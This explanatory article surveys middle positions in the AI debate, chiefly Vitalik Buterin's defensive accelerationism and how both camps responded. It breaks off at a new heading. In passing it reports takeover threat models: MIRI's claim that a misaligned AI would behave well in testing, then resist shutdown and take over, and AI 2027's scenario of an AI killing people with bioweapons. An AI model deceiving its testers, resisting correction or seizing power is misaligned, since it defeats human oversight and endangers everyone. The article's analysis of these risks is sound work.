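# Middle positions in the AI debate and the criticism they draw from both sides

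## What do the two camps believe, and what counts as a middle position?

News reports often describe the public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between two camps. The doom-leaning camp believes advanced AI is likely enough to cause human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, that the world should slow or stop its development. Opponents call members of this camp "doomers", often as an insult. The accelerationist camp believes developers should build AI as fast as possible with few restrictions.

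A middle position rejects each camp's central recommendation. The two best known are defensive accelerationism (d/acc) and "AI as normal technology". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed d/acc in 2023, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the "normal technology" thesis in 2025. Neither position is simply halfway between the camps.

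### The case for slowing or stopping

*The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in February 2025, gives the argument in its strictest form. MIRI, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, has worked on the dangers of AI since 2005.

MIRI's argument starts with the claim that human ability is not a natural stopping point for machines. In three days, the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing better than any person, and transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. MIRI therefore expects AI of roughly human generality to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster.

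Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Developers train a modern system by rewarding certain behaviour rather than writing those aims in line by line, and they mostly cannot read the inner workings of the resulting network. The system's aims may match the intended ones during training and diverge from them afterwards. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and gave them, among other things, a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Testing is of limited help because a capable system with the wrong aims would behave well until it had a real chance of taking over.

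If both points hold, loss of control follows. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a system that pursues its goal competently will tend to resist interference, even without malice. Humans would then lose to it, as chess players lose to top chess programs. Engineers usually get new technology to work by failing and trying again, but a serious failure here would leave no chance to try again. MIRI concludes that governments should ban the development of superintelligence worldwide, starting by tracking the hardware and confining advanced work to monitored sites so they can shut it down.

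MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not act soon, but few people are as sure. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of 50 percent from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, and 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, whose figure includes deliberate misuse. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the most cited scientists in the field, has suggested 10 percent over twenty years as a figure for governments and has also put the risk at more than 50 percent. These are very imprecise personal judgments. But the case for slowing down does not need a figure as high as 90 percent, because a one-in-ten chance of extinction would be intolerable in any other industry.

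The camp's demands vary as much as its probabilities. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it and kept building, which did not contradict the statement because it does not mention slowing down. In October 2025 a stronger statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The final wording also requires strong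 public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories.

### The case for speed

The accelerationist argument starts from economic growth instead. Its best-known statement is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), by Marc Andreessen, who runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He argues that everything else people value depends on growth, which can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, he concludes that lasting growth has to come from technology. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture about 2 percent of the value they create, while the rest goes to society.

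If that is right, slowing AI development would lead to deaths that AI could have helped to prevent, such as those from disease and car crashes. Andreessen calls such deaths "a form of murder".

Accelerationists also distrust central control. Andreessen draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that useful knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers, where no planner can collect it. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue in evolutionary terms that many competing experiments find what works, that regulation reduces their variety, and that regulators' models of society are too crude to steer it. Andreessen also warned that the proposed regulation could create a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, sheltered from startups and open-source rivals, according to Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023).

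Jezos and bayeslord wanted to base their case on something deeper than economics. They argue that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, that intelligence and capitalism are such arrangements, and that people should therefore help the process along, even if minds eventually leave biology behind. This is the weakest part of the case, because the fact that a process tends to happen is no reason to assist it. A reader illustrated the problem in a reply with the story of a doctor who will not treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients are due to return to the ecosystem. The arguments about growth and dispersed knowledge do not depend on the physics, and most people in the camp seem not to rely on it.

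The two camps address each other's arguments directly less often than the volume of debate suggests. Andreessen's argument about delay assumes that people will stay in control of AI, which he asserts but hardly defends. The lives that faster development would save are irrelevant if MIRI is right about control, but if it is wrong, a long halt could lead to a great many deaths. Both camps do address comparative advantage, the economic law that even a party that is better at everything gains from trading with a weaker one. Andreessen infers from it that people will always have work. MIRI answers that the law holds only while the stronger party gains more from trade than from force, and notes that humans did not keep trading with horses after the car arrived.

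### How the opposition hardened

The accelerationist camp took its name and slogans from effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon co-founded under the name Beff Jezos. He announced it on Twitter in May 2022 in a post he later admitted was partly a joke, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic history of the movement. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement to do the most good possible, whose members took up AI risk early. In a March 2023 conversation, transcribed as diyhpl.us' *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled that the founders had bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety, so opposition to the other camp came before most of the doctrine.

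By then ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, had brought newspaper coverage to a niche dispute. The call for a six-month pause appeared that same month, and Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the danger might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) included both his remark and the pause letter in its account of the split.

Andreessen's manifesto followed on 16 October 2023. In a section headed "The Enemy", he describes a six-decade campaign of demoralization against technology, which he thinks operates under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". He says the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but the list puts a researcher who studies biased hiring software in the same category as someone who expects extinction. It also leaves little room for anyone who would slow some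 things down and speed others up. The two pseudonymous founders of e/acc are first on his list of "patron saints".

The founders sometimes expressed milder views than their slogans suggested. The New Atlantis reports that both repeatedly endorsed work on aligning AI with human welfare and objected to fear as the main guide for policy. The slogans spread more widely than these views, including "decel", short for decelerationist, as a name for opponents. Three years later, eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) described political action committees that Andreessen and his allies fund, an effort led by Anthropic to match them, and accelerationists who call the other side a well-financed doomsday "cult".

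### The third side

Critics of the AI industry, including the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and Margaret Mitchell, reject both camps. They are concerned with what companies are doing with AI now: biased decisions about welfare and criminal justice, poorly paid hidden labour, the use of artists' work, and the power of a few firms. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, written in late 2023, presents effective altruism and e/acc as two versions of one Silicon Valley outlook. It argues that both assume enormously powerful AI is close, which draws attention away from present harm and benefits the people who own AI companies. Prospect made a similar case in early 2024, using TESCREAL, an acronym coined by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, for a family of ideas running from transhumanism to longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present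 decisions). The criticism has not softened as AI has improved. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, calls the belief in coming superintelligence cult-like and treats it as investors' hype.

Maréchal describes superintelligence as a sentient and omnipotent being, but MIRI's argument requires only that it competently pursue a goal. The charge of convenience also fits the heads of AI companies much better than it fits MIRI, whose proposed ban would end those companies' main project. The complaint about attention still holds, because a legislature that spends its year on extinction has less time for welfare algorithms, whether or not the extinction argument is sound.

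These critics don't fit on a single line from "stop" to "go". *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a forum post from mid-2023, proposed a triangle instead and noted that on almost every question two of the groups agree against the third. Doom-leaning people and industry critics agree that AI poses serious risks that accelerationists play down. Industry critics and accelerationists agree that extinction is a distraction. Accelerationists and doom-leaning people agree that AI is advancing very fast and that the critics refuse to see it. The post gives the example of a public debate in which Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that AI is an existential threat. Their opponents were Yann LeCun, an enthusiast for AI, and Melanie Mitchell, a researcher who doubted that AI could become such a threat in the near term. LeCun and Mitchell reached the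 same conclusion but had different concerns.

The triangle also simplifies the debate. One commenter on the post preferred separate scales for how dangerous AI is, how hard the danger is to avert, and how much corporate power matters, because people combine their answers in many ways. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) likewise describes a range of competing voices rather than two sides.

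### Three ways to be in the middle

The industry critics technically fit the definition of a middle position, since they want neither a halt for fear of extinction nor unrestrained speed, but it is clearer to count them as a third side because they mostly dismiss the question that divides the camps. People who do address that question can disagree with both camps about the forecast, or about the direction or pace of AI development.

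The forecast is about how far AI will go and how soon. Much of the argument concerns strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), which means AI that can learn, adapt and act on its own at least as well as top humans across nearly all tasks. Amadori and three colleagues use the term "replacement doctrine" for the view that AI will take over many human tasks without overturning the economy or the international order. They are outsiders to this view and work at ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture. Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as normal technology" roughly fits the label. They think people should understand and govern AI like earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They put great weight on diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use rather than its invention or release, and on resilience, a society's ability to absorb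 and recover from harm that it did not predict or prevent. They dispute the picture of superintelligence that the extinction argument starts from.

This sets them apart from both camps, since the loudest people in each expect AI to become enormously powerful. Their view may be more common than the public debate suggests. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, argues that most opponents of the doom-leaning camp are "normalizers", who doubt superintelligence and hold the same opinions about AI as about any other technology. His claim is an impression from reading and conversation, but it would explain why so many self-described optimists show little interest in the machines that e/acc celebrates.

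Direction is about which technologies to speed up. Buterin, unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that AI could cause extinction. He proposes accelerating technologies that favour defence, decentralization and democracy over those that favour attack or concentrated power. His proposal relies on the idea of an offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology makes attacking or defending easier and cheaper. The doom-leaning camp has its own version of selective acceleration. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) presents the superintelligence statement as a call for controllable tools in health, energy and education, and denies that its supporters want to slow AI in general. The two proposals differ partly in emphasis, since the statement centres on a ban and Buterin's proposal centres on building.

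People with a middle position on pace accept that AI is dangerous but would keep developing it, more slowly or with more safeguards. The commenter who wanted separate scales thought the forum post had left these people out, especially the heads of the leading AI companies, and summed up their view as believing that AI is risky but will save everyone if developers get it right. The commenter also thought the general public finds this position the most confusing.

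| Position | Expects superintelligence? | Takes extinction seriously? | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom-leaning camp | Yes, perhaps soon | Yes | Slow or stop |
| Accelerationist camp | Often | No | Build as fast as possible |
| Industry critics | No | No, or as a low priority | Deal with present harms and corporate power |
| "AI as normal technology" (forecast) | Disputes the idea | Doubts the argument for it | Adapt institutions, build resilience |
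| d/acc (direction) | Treats it as a real possibility | Yes | Speed up defensive technologies |
| Cautious builders (pace) | Yes | Yes | Continue, with more care |

A person's place in such a table depends partly on who draws it up. eNCA classes Amodei as a doomer, though his company builds some of the most advanced AI. It reserves the "cautious middle" for firms such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and attributes their caution largely to a wish to avoid political trouble. A partisan would sort them differently. Psychologists have found a similar disagreement over news coverage, called the hostile media effect, in which partisans on both sides judge the same neutral report to be biased against them.

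## What does defensive accelerationism propose?

Buterin (2023) wrote *My techno-optimism* in reply to Andreessen's manifesto, six weeks after it appeared. He shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thinks its direction matters as well as its speed. Some inventions make the world better much more reliably than others, and he doubts that companies pursuing profit will pick those inventions without deliberate effort by everyone else.

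### The cost of delay, and why AI is an exception

Buterin begins by agreeing with accelerationists about the benefits of technology. Life expectancy rose enormously over the past century, in rich and poor countries alike. The world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward are visible on a chart of life expectancy, but the gains from food, sanitation and medicine are far larger. If technology does this much good, even a decade of delay is extremely harmful. Buterin thinks the US drug regulator is far too slow to approve treatments, and he notes that past fears of overpopulation helped inspire forced sterilization in India. He is therefore uneasy about arguments for slowing technology down, including his own.

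His first qualification concerns the environment, where he argues that new technology often fixes the problems older technology caused, but only when people set out to make it do so. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate drew engineers and research money to them. These cases are good evidence that societies can steer technology, but they are less reassuring about AI, because smog and ozone loss built up slowly enough for governments to notice the damage and then act.

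AI is Buterin's main exception. He compares it to the moment when humans surpassed monkeys, because he sees it as a new kind of mind that could overtake ours. History does support people who call AI "just another technology", since those who feared the printing press or the telephone turned out to be wrong. But Buterin accepts MIRI's point that a system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and protect itself. He also cites a 2022 survey in which, by his account, machine learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5 to 10 percent on average. He is wary of speculative stories with many steps, and says only that this one has survived enough scrutiny to be worth some worry.

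Buterin also wants more than survival. When he asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligence that they would want to live in, most chose Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machines run everything and humans, whom Buterin considers pets, live comfortably with little to decide. He finds *Star Trek*, where people still command the computers, even less plausible. An adult who was legally the slave of an eight-year-old could probably talk the child into signing a release, and a superintelligence would have a similar advantage over its owners.

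### Why both camps' plans worry him

Besides AI itself, Buterin fears people who would use it to hold power. Rulers of large old empires could not watch everyone, so opponents could regroup somewhere out of reach. Modern transport made distance less of an obstacle, and AI could let rulers watch everyone by processing all the data that surveillance collects. When the essay was written, OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin worries that a political elite of 500 could use similar tools to control a country. Robot armies would also replace the soldiers and officials who have sometimes refused to carry out atrocities, and a regime with these advantages might never fall.

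He sees this danger in the plans of both camps. Some people who fear extinction want a single international consortium to build advanced AI, which he thinks would become a small world government. Accelerationists who celebrate American military technology have to assume that the strongest country is and will remain on the right side. He had just seen another example at OpenAI, where a board of five had tried to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, on the basis of secret information and would not explain why.

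Buterin also ran nine small polls on social media. In every one, a majority preferred a ten-year delay of advanced AI to a ten-year monopoly for any company, government or international body, and in seven the margin was at least two to one. People who follow the co-founder of a cryptocurrency network probably distrust central authority more than most, so the polls are weak evidence about the public. But they led him to ask whether a ban on the most advanced research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, might be more popular than licensing.

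The usual alternative to a monopoly is many AIs that keep one another in check. Buterin doubted that such a balance would last. Ethereum's community brought the leading program's share of the network down from over 70 percent to under 45, but only through sustained effort to stop any one program from dominating. With recursive self-improvement, the strongest AI might pull ahead too quickly for anyone to restore the balance.

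### What the "d" stands for

Buterin proposes making attacks harder. He argues that when attacking is easy, people need a powerful protector, which can then become a threat itself. Small communities that can easily defend themselves don't need one and can govern themselves as they like. His examples are Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where some societies long lived without a state. Mountains protected both, while the open Eurasian steppe had no such barrier and, in his view, had some of the worst government.

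A few hand-picked regions can't establish a general rule, and Switzerland's freedom has other causes too. His everyday examples are more convincing. When computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers. Faster vaccines reduce the pressure to punish people who spread a disease, and good tools for detecting scams and falsehoods reduce conflict over censorship.

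The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and differential. Defence alone is not enough. A medieval castle was an excellent defence, but it also kept the lord in charge. Decentralization means people's protection should not depend on one powerful operator, and democracy means they should share in the decisions. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies relative to others.

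A year later Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explained the combination by removing each part in turn. Decentralized acceleration without defence is e/acc with more participants, and it leaves everyone exposed to attack. Defence without decentralization leads towards universal surveillance, and the central authority may itself cause the disaster. Defence without acceleration gives up the benefits of growth and is unstable, because whoever quietly breaks the agreement gets ahead.

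### The four kinds of defence

The essay sorts defensive technologies into the physical and the digital, and then divides each group in two.

Large-scale physical defence includes missile shields, but Buterin is more interested in infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than the blasts and initial radiation. Starlink, a satellite internet service, helped keep Ukraine online during the Russian invasion.

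Biological defence covers air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, wastewater testing for new viruses, and vaccines that local facilities can make from public instructions. Buterin wants the world to be able to make vaccines or other preventive treatments widely available within a month of the start of an outbreak.

Cyber defence protects computers and the data on them. One example is the separate security chip in many phones, which can stay secure even if an attacker takes over the rest of the device. Another is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving one fact without revealing others. A voter could use it to prove that she is a citizen without revealing which one.

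Information defence deals with falsehood and manipulation, where people may disagree about who the attacker is. Everyone agrees that emptying a stranger's digital wallet is theft, but people often disagree about whether a political post is misleading. Buterin's favourite example is Community Notes, a Twitter system that selects corrections approved by users from across the political spectrum rather than the most popular ones.

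The categories are loose in places. Buterin admits he is stretching the word "defence" when he includes pol.is, a tool that helps divided groups find points of agreement. He also concedes that some technologies will be hard to classify, though he thinks principles such as freedom have hard cases too.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how biological defence could replace compulsion. Suppose each person with a new airborne infection passes it to 1.5 others on average, a figure epidemiologists call the reproduction number. A hundred cases lead to 150 new ones, those lead to 225, and the tenth round of infection adds about 5,800.

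Now suppose that cleaner indoor air prevents a quarter of those infections, and cheap tests prevent a fifth of the rest because people who test positive stay at home. The reproduction number becomes 1.5 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.9. The same hundred cases lead to 90, then 81, and only about 35 in the tenth round. The outbreak dies out after roughly 1,000 cases, without a lockdown. With only one of the measures, the outbreak would keep growing, because the reproduction number would be 1.125 with cleaner air alone and 1.2 with testing alone.

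The example assumes that enough buildings have filters before the virus arrives, that the two measures work independently, and that most people who test positive can afford to stay at home. It also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, although many infections happen within households. A more contagious disease would need much stronger measures. Lowering the reproduction number from 6 to 0.9 takes a cut of 85 percent. Somebody also has to pay for the filters, and a government that required them in its building code would still be using compulsion, though a much milder kind.

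Buterin tells a similar story set in 2042. Air filtering has already slowed a new virus, and 60 percent of people wear a mask when a pocket air tester detects it and stay home if they test positive. That is enough to push the reproduction number below 1, and a disease that might have been five times worse than Covid disappears in two months. He uses the story to illustrate the goal and gives no model to support the 60 percent figure.

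### An older idea with a political condition

The principle of choosing which technologies come first is about two decades older than d/acc. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it "differential technological development" in the early 2000s. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and several colleagues, mostly at Oxford, turned it into advice for research funders and governments. They emphasized that the order of inventions matters, because a vaccine platform does more good if it exists before the engineered virus does.

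Buterin credits this literature and tells effective altruists that d/acc is a rebranding of it with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. That description understates the change, because Bostrom's principle alone allows any protective technology, including mass surveillance. Bostrom later described a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that streams video and audio to automated monitors, as a thought experiment about what preventing catastrophe might require. Buterin uses the same scenario as a warning about safety without decentralization. D/acc therefore rules out some risk-reducing technologies because they would give too much power to whoever ran them.

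He also had a different audience in mind, namely developers. He thought the AI safety movement mainly told them to stop, while e/acc told them they were already heroes. D/acc gives them something to build and possibly sell.

### From an essay to programmes

Some of the work began before the term "defensive accelerationism" existed. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, was already paying for air-quality monitoring, ultraviolet research, vaccines and early detection of epidemics. It requires the projects it supports to be open source.

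Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, then launched def/acc, a programme for founders of defensive technology companies. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism, announced the programme in 2024 when it released an interview with Buterin, and said his essay had inspired it. The incubator's co-founder Matt Clifford, who had helped to lead the British government's first AI Safety Summit, called defensive acceleration "one of the most important ideas in the world today".

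In November 2024, Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, hosted a day of d/acc talks on subjects from biological defence to brain research. The economist Robin Hanson and the technology policy writer Eli Dourado joined Buterin for the *d/acc closing panel* (2024). Buterin was pleased that people from such different fields had taken an interest in one another's work.

Many d/acc projects have no obvious business model, because a company usually profits by controlling something and d/acc tries to avoid central control. Buterin has proposed "deep funding" as one way to pay for them. Jurors compare a small sample of projects in pairs, competing AI models extend those comparisons to thousands of other projects, and the fund uses the models whose results best match the jurors' judgments.

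### If superintelligence comes soon

Better filters and safer phones would be useful whatever happens with AI, but they do not directly answer the extinction argument. Buterin acknowledged this in the 2023 essay and proposed that people eventually merge with the machines. Developers would start with tools that keep a person involved at every step, such as image editors rather than one-click image generators. Brain-computer interfaces would then tighten the connection, and some people might one day upload their minds. He reasoned that nobody could stop every small group with a few processors forever, so humans would need to become more capable themselves.

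That plan needs decades, but in January 2025 Buterin wrote that the most compelling criticism came from AI safety researchers, who thought there might be only a few years left and that speeding up good technology would not be enough. He responded by considering which rules he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away.

Buterin first explained why he was cautious about regulation. California's SB-1047 bill, which failed in 2024, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, or $10 million to adapt from an existing one. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, soon trained a strong model for $6 million, which suggested that thresholds based on training cost would soon be out of date. Buterin also thought armed forces were the most likely source of a catastrophe, and governments usually exempt them from regulation.

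His preferred measure is legal liability, which lets people sue over harm without lawmakers having to predict the technology. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI system does and liability would encourage them to choose tools that stay under human direction. Since many users could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, he would also accept liability for developers and for companies that offer AI as a service. His most unusual suggestion is to make the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a disaster. That would give every hospital, laboratory and data centre a financial reason to improve its security, which is already a goal of d/acc.

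The second measure is a pause button for hardware, which Buterin would support only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. It would let the world cut computing power by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. Each industrial-scale AI machine would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so governments could not quietly exempt their own armies. The scheme would not cover consumer computers.

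Buterin argues that the button would have little effect on developers until somebody pressed it, and that a year of emergency preparation could achieve more than a century of complacent work. He prefers it to the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wanted the United States to win the race and then force limits on China, because the button would bind everyone equally. But all three signatures are required, so any one of the bodies could shut down the world's large AI systems by withholding its own. That is a lot of power to allow under a philosophy based on distrust of central control, even if the bodies can only stop things. Both measures are meant to give the defences time to develop, and Buterin calls them temporary because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

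### The reply to AI 2027

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027. In its darker ending, the leading AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in mid-2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and kills almost everyone. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) expected slower progress but set that dispute aside. He objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. In the scenario, medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029, and he thought a civilization capable of that could also put sensors and filters in its buildings.

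Buterin offered rough figures for the biological case. Better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and a stronger immune response by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, and he claimed that a cut of 10 to 20 times would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. A measles case is usually estimated to cause 12 to 18 new infections in a population without immunity, so the lower half of his range might not be enough. His figures are guesses, not trial results, and an engineered virus could spread more easily than measles. But he was aiming for less than complete protection, because an AI that already held a strong position might decide against an attack that had a good chance of even partly failing.

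The defences work only if the leading AI does not control every police force, cannot hack every country's systems at once and cannot persuade people that defence is unnecessary. Buterin thought the first condition depended on choices that governments had yet to make. He was more optimistic than most security experts about defending against hacking. He argued that AI that finds bugs helps attackers at first, but once everyone has it, developers can find the bugs before they release their software. He wanted people to resist persuasion with the help of a personal AI that runs on their own device and acts in their interests. This AI could help even if it were somewhat weaker than the one trying to persuade them.

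He combined policies from both camps. He still wanted to slow the development of superintelligence, because ten years of preparation would be safer than three, and thirty safer still, and he suggested a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He supported alignment research and rules to make AI companies more transparent. But he rejected the idea that a well-meaning American laboratory should race ahead of China, and he thought hostility to openly released models had become riskier, because defence is hopeless mainly when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else.

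This is a change of emphasis from 2023, when he doubted that rival AIs could keep one another in check. By 2025, the defences he proposed depended on other actors staying fairly close behind the leader. The two positions are compatible if people can deliberately maintain that balance, as Ethereum's community tries to do, but he said less about how they would do this against a rapidly improving AI.

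### The argument in 2026

Buterin kept returning to the subject in 2026. In April, he debated Verdon, the co-founder of e/acc, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration* (2026) about whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. In May, he spoke with Dew and Pande in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (2026) about "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

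Buterin (2026) gave his fullest restatement on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA*, a reply to Alexander. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the proposal that people at a leading AI company who think it is building something that could end the world should quit and tell the media and governments. Alexander opposed this because he wanted to keep open an option he called plan C. Companies that care about alignment would build as large a lead as possible, pause together when AI was about to become truly dangerous, and use the remaining time to make one system safe. They would release it just before less careful rivals caught up.

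Buterin thinks plan C, despite its gentler tone, amounts in practice to the openly nationalist case for racing. Both rest on the belief that "we" are the good people and should therefore get there first. He objects using an old argument of Alexander's, that people should prefer methods that favor those who are right, such as reasoned debate, over methods that don't, such as violence. A race for a decisive lead also fails this test, because any group convinced of its own goodness can run one. Buterin claimed only medium confidence in these views and said anyone with more was "totally crazy".

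His alternatives follow from the earlier essays. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists open access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) adds a proposal to split model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Splitting them would presumably prevent any single holder from running the system alone.

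## How did each camp respond to defensive accelerationism?

Both camps liked Buterin's 2023 essay, at least at first. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in early 2024, said it had won praise from people who wanted to speed AI up and from people who were frightened of it, during what he called a civil war between them. Andreessen reposted it approvingly, although it was a reply to his manifesto, and so did AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, a social media account that warns of extinction. Wiblin believed nothing else had ever pleased them both. In January 2025 Buterin described the reactions as mostly positive, with some criticism.

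Some of the praise came from people outside the camps. Roberts (2023) praised Buterin in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*. Michael Nielsen (2023), a researcher at the Astera Institute, wrote in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that he admired Buterin's essay because it did not try to derive everything from one principle. He counts e/acc among the visions that do, which he thinks are attractive as simple models but work horribly in practice.

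### What the agreement covered

Readers agreed with different parts of the essay. Buterin had encouraged this by telling e/acc supporters that d/acc was a "subspecies of e/acc" and telling effective altruists that it was a new name for one of their ideas. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, took up the first description and placed him closer to the accelerationists. It also thanked him for giving little space to "sci-fi fantasies of destructive AI". But Buterin treats extinction as a real possibility in the essay, and in an interview he put the chance of an outcome that bad at 8 or 9 percent, down from about 10 the year before.

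Wiblin and Buterin both thought the essay worked because it took the threat of an inescapable totalitarian government as seriously as extinction. Wiblin suspected that many arguments about technical risk were really about whether to trust authority. People who fear concentrated power most will resist the case for AI risk if every remedy they hear about requires a powerful central body. He traced his own trust in government partly to growing up in Australia. Buterin replied that he came from Russia, where the police let protests happen and then use cameras and facial recognition to find the participants.

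Wiblin also suggested, less flatteringly, that everyone loved the essay because it never chose a side. In it, Buterin told enthusiasts that technology is usually good and worriers that AI might be an exception, without saying which consideration should decide policy. Buterin replied that policy has more than one dimension, and that he could achieve more by influencing what people build than by arguing only about speed.

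That was a reasonable choice, but it left the camps' central dispute open, and Buterin's own estimate of the risk makes that dispute especially hard to settle. Wiblin, whose estimate was similar, pointed out that a risk of one in a thousand would justify going fast and a risk of one in two would make the current path crazy. Between 1 and 10 percent, it is unclear whether slowing down is justified. Buterin compared this to Covid, which was bad enough for some people to demand lockdowns and mild enough for others to call it flu.

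Soon after the essay appeared, a reader on a forum popular with AI safety researchers wrote that d/acc could not unite everyone because some people think society also has to slow down or pause certain technologies.

### Repair after the damage

Another forum reader objected that Buterin's examples of technology repairing earlier damage, such as ozone depletion, were all problems people had lived with for years. A superintelligence may leave nobody to make the repair. The objection applies MIRI's "no second try" argument to defence.

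Buterin's best answer is that people can install most of his defences before anything goes wrong. An air filter removes a virus even if nobody has identified it yet. In the 80,000 Hours interview he imagined a plague that kills 45 percent of the people it infects and spreads from each of them to 18 others. Wastewater tests and unusual patterns of complaints on social media would reveal it early. Filters and ultraviolet light might reduce the 18 to nine or fewer. Within days of sequencing the virus, health workers could have a nasal vaccine, perhaps made by a printer in every village.

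If filtering the air only halves the spread, however, and the warnings and stronger immune responses he proposed in 2025 reduce it by a further factor of 4.5, each case still causes two more and the outbreak keeps doubling. His 2025 calculation gave a better result because he assumed that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of four. Under the more modest assumption, stopping the outbreak depends almost entirely on the vaccine.

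Buterin also needs governments to pay in advance for protection against something that hasn't happened. After he criticized *AI 2027* on these grounds, a reader asked why nobody had already built the defences he described. The reader noted that even Covid had not persuaded governments to shut down experiments that make viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in rapid protection. Buterin himself told Wiblin that many useful measures were not happening, even though they would need no authoritarianism and would take "maybe at most $5 billion of government money". The pandemic suggests that defence usually won't come first, although he has shown that it can.

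Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, agreed that slower AI progress would leave time for more defensive technology. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how fast AI will progress.

Nielsen raised a version of the problem that does not depend on superintelligence. He thinks humanity has coped with dangerous inventions so far through a feedback loop, in which worse threats provoke stronger efforts to govern them. He approves of d/acc because he sees it as a way to strengthen that loop. But he worries about what he calls "recipes for ruin", meaning technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make for anyone who knew how. Once that knowledge spread, no government could control its use, so the only protection would be not to discover it.

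Nielsen considers d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, he calls it a good start that leaves out the main long-run problem. Buterin's defences might block some of these recipes, but faster science of any kind, including defensive science, also makes somebody more likely to find one.

### Whether AI favours the attacker

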